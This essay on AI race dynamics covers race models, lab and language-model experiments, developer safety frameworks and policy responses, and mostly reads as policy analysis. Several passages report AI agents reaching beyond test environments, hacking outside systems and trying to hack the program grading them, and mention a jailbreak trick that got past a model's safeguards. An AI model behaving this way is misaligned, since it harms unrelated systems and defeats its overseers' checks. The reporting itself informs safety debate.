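Projects can also differ in how many competitors they face. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated up to about a thousand developers, each of which raced against its neighbours in a network. Each developer's strategy was to be either always careful or always careless, and occasionally one copied the strategy of a neighbour that was doing better. Careless developers worked faster but could lose everything in a disaster.

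In an evenly mixed population, where every developer races against every other, carelessness often spreads even though they would all do better if everyone were careful. If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, this happens when their chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Placing the developers on a grid with four neighbours each barely changed the result.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then used networks in which most developers have only a few rivals and a handful, called hubs, have very many. Carelessness became much less common, probably because a careless hub earns half as much once its neighbours copy it, while a careful hub earns more. With a 50% chance of disaster and a prize worth 100 per round, and ignoring small profits along the way, a careless developer earns 75 against a careful one but only 37.5 against another careless one. Two careful developers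 earn 50 each.

The researchers also made some of the hubs permanently careful. When the prize was close, doing this to the few best-connected hubs made the other developers much safer. In very long races, one careful developer in the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone careful. But in some of those races the risk was low, and society would have gained more from speed.

This is not evidence that large projects make a race safer, because the hubs have more rivals than other developers but no more compute or capability. They are influential because the model adds up their earnings across many races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the benefit nearly disappeared. A disaster in the model also harms only the developers that took the risk, so the model may describe ordinary product failures in a large industry, but it is a poor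 guide to a catastrophe that a few leading projects could cause for everyone.

### Caution against gambling

Either side can win in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model with public capabilities, so we can directly compare the leader's caution with the follower's risk-taking. The next table shows the model's solutions for unequal states with an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10. The lead is in the same units as before, so a lead of 1 equals the delay that complete safety would cause.

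| Lead | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Follower's chance of winning | Total risk | Share of risk from the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 30% | 71% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 19% | 53% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 10% | 9% | 94% |

The leader's caution clearly outweighs the follower's recklessness here, because a follower that falls further behind becomes only slightly more reckless and wins less often. But short leads help little. If complete safety would take a year, a three-month lead lowers the risk from 78% to 71%.

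Stafford and colleagues can reach the opposite result because they assume that being behind makes a system more dangerous in itself. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that is behind can build a system as safe as the leader's if it accepts the same delay. This second assumption is better if safety comes mainly from time spent on testing, and a lead should then reduce the risk. But if safety comes mainly from knowledge that only the most advanced project has, a capable and hostile follower could be more dangerous than an equal.

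The leader's caution also reduces the risk less if a follower can cause a disaster without winning. If each state in the last row of the table deployed its system regardless of who won, with the same safety as before, the risk would rise from 9% to 79%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the follower is harmless, which is why the leader in that model can let it race.

With a long lead, nearly all the remaining danger comes from the follower, so making the leader still more careful would barely reduce the risk. Reducing the follower's enmity would help far more. With a lead of 1, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.5 would lower the risk from 9% to about 0.1%, because the follower would take more care and would hardly ever win. At a tie, the same reduction on both sides would lower the risk only from 78% to 60%.

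## Experiments and simulation games

In theory, a follower may drop out of a race, hold back or gamble, depending on how far behind it is and how bad a disaster would be. Researchers can test such predictions by paying people to play simplified races. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race for technological supremacy.

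### The rules of the race

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

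The winner of the race could lose all its earnings if it had chosen Unsafe. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser always kept its round earnings.

These rules make racing very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even at a maximum risk of 90%. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 7 points at 90%. At 10%, each can expect 61 points, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

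### What people chose

After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

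The researchers added the 10% group later, when the first results did not match their model. People in this group chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in the other two (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016). However, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

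Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Their log-odds of choosing it were higher by 0.863 in a simple regression (p < 0.001) and by 0.607 in the most detailed one (p = 0.002). The smaller increase is enough to take a player from an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

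### Weak evidence on falling behind

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, each step a player is ahead lowers their log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048), enough to reduce a 50% chance to 43%. If the regression leaves out the player's first choice, the reduction is 0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

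Both figures apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The next table adds up the published coefficients to show the other cases. A negative number means players with a bigger lead chose Unsafe less often.

| Previous round | Effect of one step of lead, including first choice | Effect of one step of lead, without first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 |
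| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The effect of being ahead differed significantly between these players and those who had just chosen Safe (p = 0.011 with the first choice included). In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position, the coefficient is slightly positive and not significant at the 5% level.

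The preregistered type of regression, which allows for differences between pairs, is inconclusive about the effect of position (−0.286, p = 0.064), and the effect of the rival's choice also becomes marginal (0.282, p = 0.057).

The effect of being ahead or behind is hard to study in this game because everyone starts level. A player can fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than its rival, so the players who are behind tend to be the more cautious ones. Their caution could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their results as causal, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

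A follower who chooses Unsafe may also just be collecting the extra 1.4 points a round, not gambling. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up risks nothing by choosing Unsafe. In a real race, a developer that had already lost could still cause a disaster that harmed everyone, including itself.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The average for people was 56%.

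People's play varied much more than any model's. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, whereas every recorded Claude Opus 5 sequence belonged to one of two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns.

The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of what people did next, with 48% of the predictive weight, and it was similarly important for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, it had only 4% of the weight, while the gap between the players had 44%. This is weak evidence that GPT-5-nano responded to falling behind, because it chose Unsafe so rarely that the analysis could not predict those choices better than chance.

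Fernández Domingos and Han had built a theoretical model of the game in which players copy strategies that earn more. According to Pham and colleagues, its main version predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People showed no such drop between 60% and 90%. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never did when it was high.

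The prompt included a sentence about a company executive's attitude to risk. Changing it from the most cautious version to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with their choices (r = −0.015). The results of a simulated race may therefore depend more on the prompt than on competition.

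It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but a plausible sequence of moves is not enough to show this.

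### Three to five players

Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payments in each round and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of extra competitors.

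The effect of position depended on the model and its instructions. The table combines the three levels of maximum risk and counts players tied for first place as leaders.

| Model | Executive's attitude to risk | Leader (% Unsafe) | Middle (% Unsafe) | Last (% Unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Not mentioned | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| GPT-5-nano | Cautious | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5-nano | Moderate | 41 | 38 | 33 |
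| GPT-5-nano | Bold | 63 | 54 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Not mentioned | 84 | 85 | 87 |

If risk was not mentioned, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but with a moderate or bold executive, it took more risks when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is partly mechanical, because Unsafe choices put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to how much risk it took.

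### Do weaker players give up or gamble?

Economists have run laboratory patent races for much longer, and some of these give players unequal positions. Harris and Vickers' 1987 model predicts that a leader will invest more than its follower, and that the race will come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widens. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested this model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and that a wider gap did not bring the race close to a monopoly. Zizzo concluded that the experiment gave the theory only limited support.

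*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which some players started as leaders and others as followers, and players could benefit from one another's research. Effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players who started behind were also less likely to win. These results fit the theory better than Zizzo's do, and they suggest that both sides put in less effort when one is ahead.

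Fernández Domingos and Han's review of earlier contest experiments reports that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect also depends on the rules, gender and whether people have won or lost before. A weaker player could therefore put in less effort but take greater risks with the work it does.

The AI race experiments can't show whether a follower is giving up or gambling, because Unsafe development is both faster and riskier, and players can't drop out.

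### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games allow a much wider range of actions. *Intelligence Rising*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, describes a training game in which participants play political leaders, their AI advisers, and the chief executives and senior staff of technology firms. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the first structured version, in which eight players in teams of two ran the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent.

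Each organisation had a limited amount of AI "talent" to divide between research and products every turn. It rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, and the dice decided whether the project succeeded. Progress on earlier technologies unlocked later ones. Players could change the distribution of talent during the game, for example by poaching. Avin and colleagues do not report how much talent each organisation started with, so readers cannot tell how unequal the teams were.

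In those early games, players nearly always kept putting all their available research resources into more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. Players often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to do well. Cooperation was easier when it started early or when players recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology that was nearly finished.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for limiting catastrophic risks, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align. Avin and colleagues also report espionage and sabotage between players. Most of the mathematical models omit such tactics, and a follower in them can only speed up, slow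 down or drop out. If these tactics are realistic, a leader may have to give up part of its lead to defend itself.

The organisers also observed that weak players had little effect on the outcome, but in earlier, freeform games rather than in the 43. People in the freeform games chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome "depended heavily on the 'world model' of the game's facilitator". A facilitator who expects small organisations to be unimportant will tend to rule that their plans fail, so the observation may reflect what the organisers already believed.

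Some evidence supports taking role play seriously. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in someone else's position. But that research concerned conflicts whose outcomes were known, and nobody can yet check a game about AGI against real outcomes.

How often an event occurs in these games is a poor guide to how likely it is in reality. The organisers encouraged players of the freeform games to include some unlikely actions, and both versions speed up technological progress to keep the game interesting. Facilitators' recollections of 43 games also can't isolate the effect of teams' resources, because nobody varied those resources while keeping everything else the same. The games are most useful for suggesting possibilities, such as sabotage by a rival, that researchers could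 then examine with models and experiments.

### How to test unequal projects

Neither Fernández Domingos and Han nor Pham and colleagues gave any player more capacity at the start. A simple improvement would be to give one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start of zero, one or three steps. Chance would then decide who was behind, so followers would not be people who were already more cautious. Researchers could also tell whether followers were giving up or gambling if a setback cost both players their earnings and either player could drop out for a small payment.

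Testing the effect of skew requires more players. In each round, one player could advance by lottery, with a chance proportional to its share of resources and 1.5 times as high if it chose Unsafe. Four of the fields from earlier sections would separate the main explanations:

- Five players with 20% each and a 44-44-4-4-4 field have the same number of players and a tie at the top. Any difference in risk would come from concentration.
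- The 44-44-4-4-4 and 60-20-10-5-5 fields would test the effect of a clear leader. Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities implies that the first is far more dangerous, while the simplified version of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gives both almost the same risk.
- Two players with 50% each, compared with the 44-44-4-4-4 field, would show how much three small competitors add.

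The main outcome should be how often the winner causes a disaster. Counting Unsafe choices would give a player with 4% of the resources as much weight as one with 44%, even though the smaller player would rarely win.

Such an experiment is affordable. Suppose the difference between two fields, relative to the variation between races, were as large as the difference between the 10% and 60% groups, relative to the variation between people. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 136 races in each field, or roughly 2,300 people in total. At £7 per person, the most Fernández Domingos and Han offered, payments would come to about £16,000.

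## How real developers behave when ahead or behind

In the AI race experiments, nobody had a head start, but real developers have been racing from unequal positions for years. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a developer with a long lead should take more care than one with a rival close behind. Theories differ on what followers will do. Companies' policies, releases and public statements provide some evidence on both points, although each company decides what to publish.

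### Safety policies with an exception for rivals

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take once their models become dangerous. Some frameworks let the developer weaken these precautions if competitors don't take them too. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival.

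Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its measures might protect society only if all relevant organisations took similar measures. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a model's risk was critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from a competitor would not qualify.

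Apart from Google's, these exceptions mostly help developers that are behind. OpenAI's applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, and Anthropic's applies only when a rival has reached the dangerous level or is about to, so a developer far ahead could not use either.

The usual justification is that a second dangerous system adds little risk once the first is available. This argument is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal who can use one system gains little from another, but it is poor for loss of control, because each new system could also escape its developer.

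Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

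This promise resembles the behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only the leader can be careful and still win. But the promise depends on one developer being clearly ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in November 2026, and even if both had made the promise, each could reasonably have denied that it was leading.

### How leaders have used their leads

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after spending six months making it safer. OpenAI was far ahead of its competitors at the time. By February 2025, its lead on the Epoch index had shrunk to less than a point. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its most powerful models.

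This is some of the best evidence that a closer race makes a developer less careful, because it compares the same company at different times. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient, and it was releasing models much more often by then, so each one may have needed less testing.

OpenAI did not keep its promises even with a long lead. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never delivered the compute.

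Anthropic is a clearer case of a developer giving up a lead. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A year later, it explained that it had begun to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic probably lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot by waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that his company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. However, Anthropic was a young company with no large business to protect in 2022, and the explanation for the delay comes from Anthropic itself.

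OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). By public scores, it was then less than a point behind Anthropic, and the model of a race with public capabilities predicts almost no caution from a developer in that position. But Astra scored 169 when it came out, three points above Anthropic's best model at the time, so OpenAI may have known that it had a private lead and could give up some of it to be more cautious.

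Public pressure is another possible explanation. OpenAI had already reported an incident in which its models reached beyond their test environment. The New York Times later revealed that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Calls to slow down

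In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, so support extended beyond the companies in front.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the obstacle to a slowdown was that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. *Against racing to AGI* describes this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice for each side whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. The paper argues that the dilemma does not describe the real contest, partly because it leaves out the added danger from racing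 and partly because each side can influence what the other does.

Pachocki went further than the joint statement. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Sloan quoted him on 6 September in *Pacing consensus* (2026).

Six days later, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

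His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law.
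- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone does not slow development. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Developers would all slow down together, so their order could stay the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader gives up some of its lead to work on safety.

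Berkowitz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But public support was easy to give, and two months after the essay Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record on the Epoch index by five points. Public scores show no slowdown, though work on that model may have begun well before September, and it might have come out sooner without the call for pacing.

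### Critics of Anthropic's position

Amodei had taken a very different position in January 2026, when his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. OpenAI had the best public scores both then and in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic took the lead in June, and by September it was calling for everyone to slow down.

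The change fits many of the racing models, which predict that a developer will relax when behind and urge caution when ahead. But it also has a good explanation that doesn't involve the lead. The incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere happened between the two essays, and Amodei argued that current AI models had finally become useful for studying how alignment fails. Anthropic's position and the available evidence changed at about the same time, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the timing alone.

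In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

In his second essay, Amodei conceded "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. He wants competitors to copy its safety practices, and they are more likely to copy a leader, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

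Some evidence suggests that developers follow a leader's example on safety. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's first one in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. But a leader's example can also discourage safety commitments. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it gave competitors little reason to make one.

Other critics suspect that restraint would mainly benefit whoever is already ahead. According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said the September essay made the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites similar warnings from Cory Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

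Some of the proposed measures would hurt competitors. Anthropic's head of public policy asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to pass a law that would let the government stop the release of unsafe models. But Musk and Hassabis backed pacing even though their companies were behind, which would be surprising if pacing only locked in Anthropic's lead. Musk's support is weaker evidence than Hassabis's, because Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

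Even if the critics are right about who would profit from pacing, it could still reduce the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rule that keeps followers at a distance makes the leader more careful and also protects its prize. A government would therefore have to judge such a rule by whether the leader used the time for safety, which Amodei's outside evaluators would check.

### The White House Accord

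On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI (SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers that term, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

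The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
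- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the other three layers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no legal requirements or penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts it will not slow the race. A serious fault could still delay a particular model, since the companies promised to fix the problems their auditors find.

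Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both descriptions fit the accord's text, which leaves open the possibility of later "laws or regulations".

The concentration of compute made such an agreement easier to reach, because six signatures were enough to cover all five of the largest known developers and their most important chip supplier. Capability is much less concentrated, and the accord leaves out Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose best models were about as capable as those of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in August. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign either. If Congress turned the four layers into law for every developer, the cost of auditors and board committees would be trivial for the signatories but could be a burden for a start-up, so the worry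 about protecting incumbents would apply too.

### Do larger developers have better safety practices?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public documents and a questionnaire that some companies did not complete. Eight independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

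The table compares these grades with those of July 2025 and with the compute estimates used earlier.

| Company | Compute, end of 2025 (thousand H100-equivalents) | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | C− | C |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 996 | D | D |
| xAI | 635 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | about 160 | F | D |
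| Z.ai | no estimate | F | D |
| Alibaba | no estimate | not graded | D− |

The three developers with the most compute got the three best grades. Among the five largest developers, this would happen by chance one time in ten if size had nothing to do with safety. Including the Chinese companies makes chance a less likely explanation, but it also mixes the effect of size with that of nationality. Reviewers may find it harder to judge a company that publishes mostly in Chinese and answers to different regulators.

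Even a perfect correlation among so few companies could not show that size makes a developer careful. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all worried about AGI before they started their companies, which could explain the difference between the top three and Meta. (It doesn't explain xAI's grade, since Musk has warned about AI for years.) Meta and the Chinese companies have also released many open-weight models, which are harder to safeguard after release. A large company can hire more people to write the documents that earn good grades. And being careful might help a company grow, if Amodei is right that a reputation for safety attracts the best staff.

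The grades are also weak evidence about the kind of safety that matters most in a race to AGI, which is keeping AI as capable as humans under control. No company received better than a D for its plans to do this. The largest developers' advantage is in more ordinary practices, such as testing and disclosure.

Changes over time are more informative than the ranking. DeepSeek and Z.ai rose from F to D in five months while remaining well behind the leaders, which is evidence against the idea that followers inevitably become more careless. But the institute changed some of its indicators between editions, which may explain part of the improvement.

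### What followers have done

Google is the clearest example of a company that responded to falling behind by accepting more risk. In January 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take when releasing AI products and to speed up its internal reviews. Google had been cautious about chatbots when it faced little competition from them, so ChatGPT probably had a lot to do with the change.

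Two later cases concern disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, and published one about three weeks later. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing a safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July without a model card and published one in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for the omission.

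Neither company was hopelessly behind at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro debuted at the top of a popular leaderboard based on users' votes, and Grok 4 ranked first on the index from Artificial Analysis. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which followers take the most risk when they are close enough to win. But a late document does not prove that a company skipped the tests, and leaders have also published late.

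Meta has become more open in at least one respect since falling behind. In August 2026, when its best model was about six months behind Anthropic's, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported similar incidents, and Mascellino links these disclosures to the accord's language about models that hack other systems. Meta probably found its disclosure less embarrassing because the leaders had already admitted to such problems.

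The Chinese developer DeepSeek included almost no information on safety in its original report on R1 in January 2025. That September, a US government testing centre reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The centre had an interest in the result, since it was comparing an American industry with its main rival, but the gap is very large. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation when the journal *Nature* published its work on R1 the same month. Peer review led a developer that was behind to disclose more, even though its competitive position had not improved.

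Weak safeguards at a small developer may reflect a shortage of staff and compute rather than a gamble to catch up. Researchers could tell the difference by checking whether a follower spends a smaller share of its resources on safety when the gap to the leader changes, but companies don't publish those shares.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. The original Manhattan Project is a useful case because its leaders learned before the work was finished that the rival they feared was not close to building a bomb.

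The United States began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. By 1942 the German army had given up hope of building one in time for the war, but the Americans did not know this. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of that year because the German threat had gone. He is usually described as the only scientist who resigned on moral grounds.

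Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb on 16 July. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he didn't think his staff ever "worked harder at the speedup" than after the German surrender. He also recalled great pressure to finish before Truman met Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which opened the day after the test.

So a leader may continue at full speed even when it knows its rival has failed. The most important reason here was the war with Japan, in which every month of delay meant more deaths. The Soviet Union had also begun to replace Germany as the rival. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in early 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Models in which the leader relaxes once the runner-up is far behind leave out both motives, because in them the set of rivals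 is fixed and the leader has no other reason to hurry.

An AGI developer with a long lead could have similar reasons to keep going. It would still want the revenue and medical advances that better models might bring, and if it had beaten its domestic competitors, it could point to China as a rival. Amodei already cites authoritarian states as a reason not to pause.

The case can't show how often leaders behave this way. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime government programme, and most of its workers didn't know what they were building or how far Germany had got, so few people were in a position to argue for slowing down. Its scientists did investigate the worst danger they could think of. Before the test, they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not.
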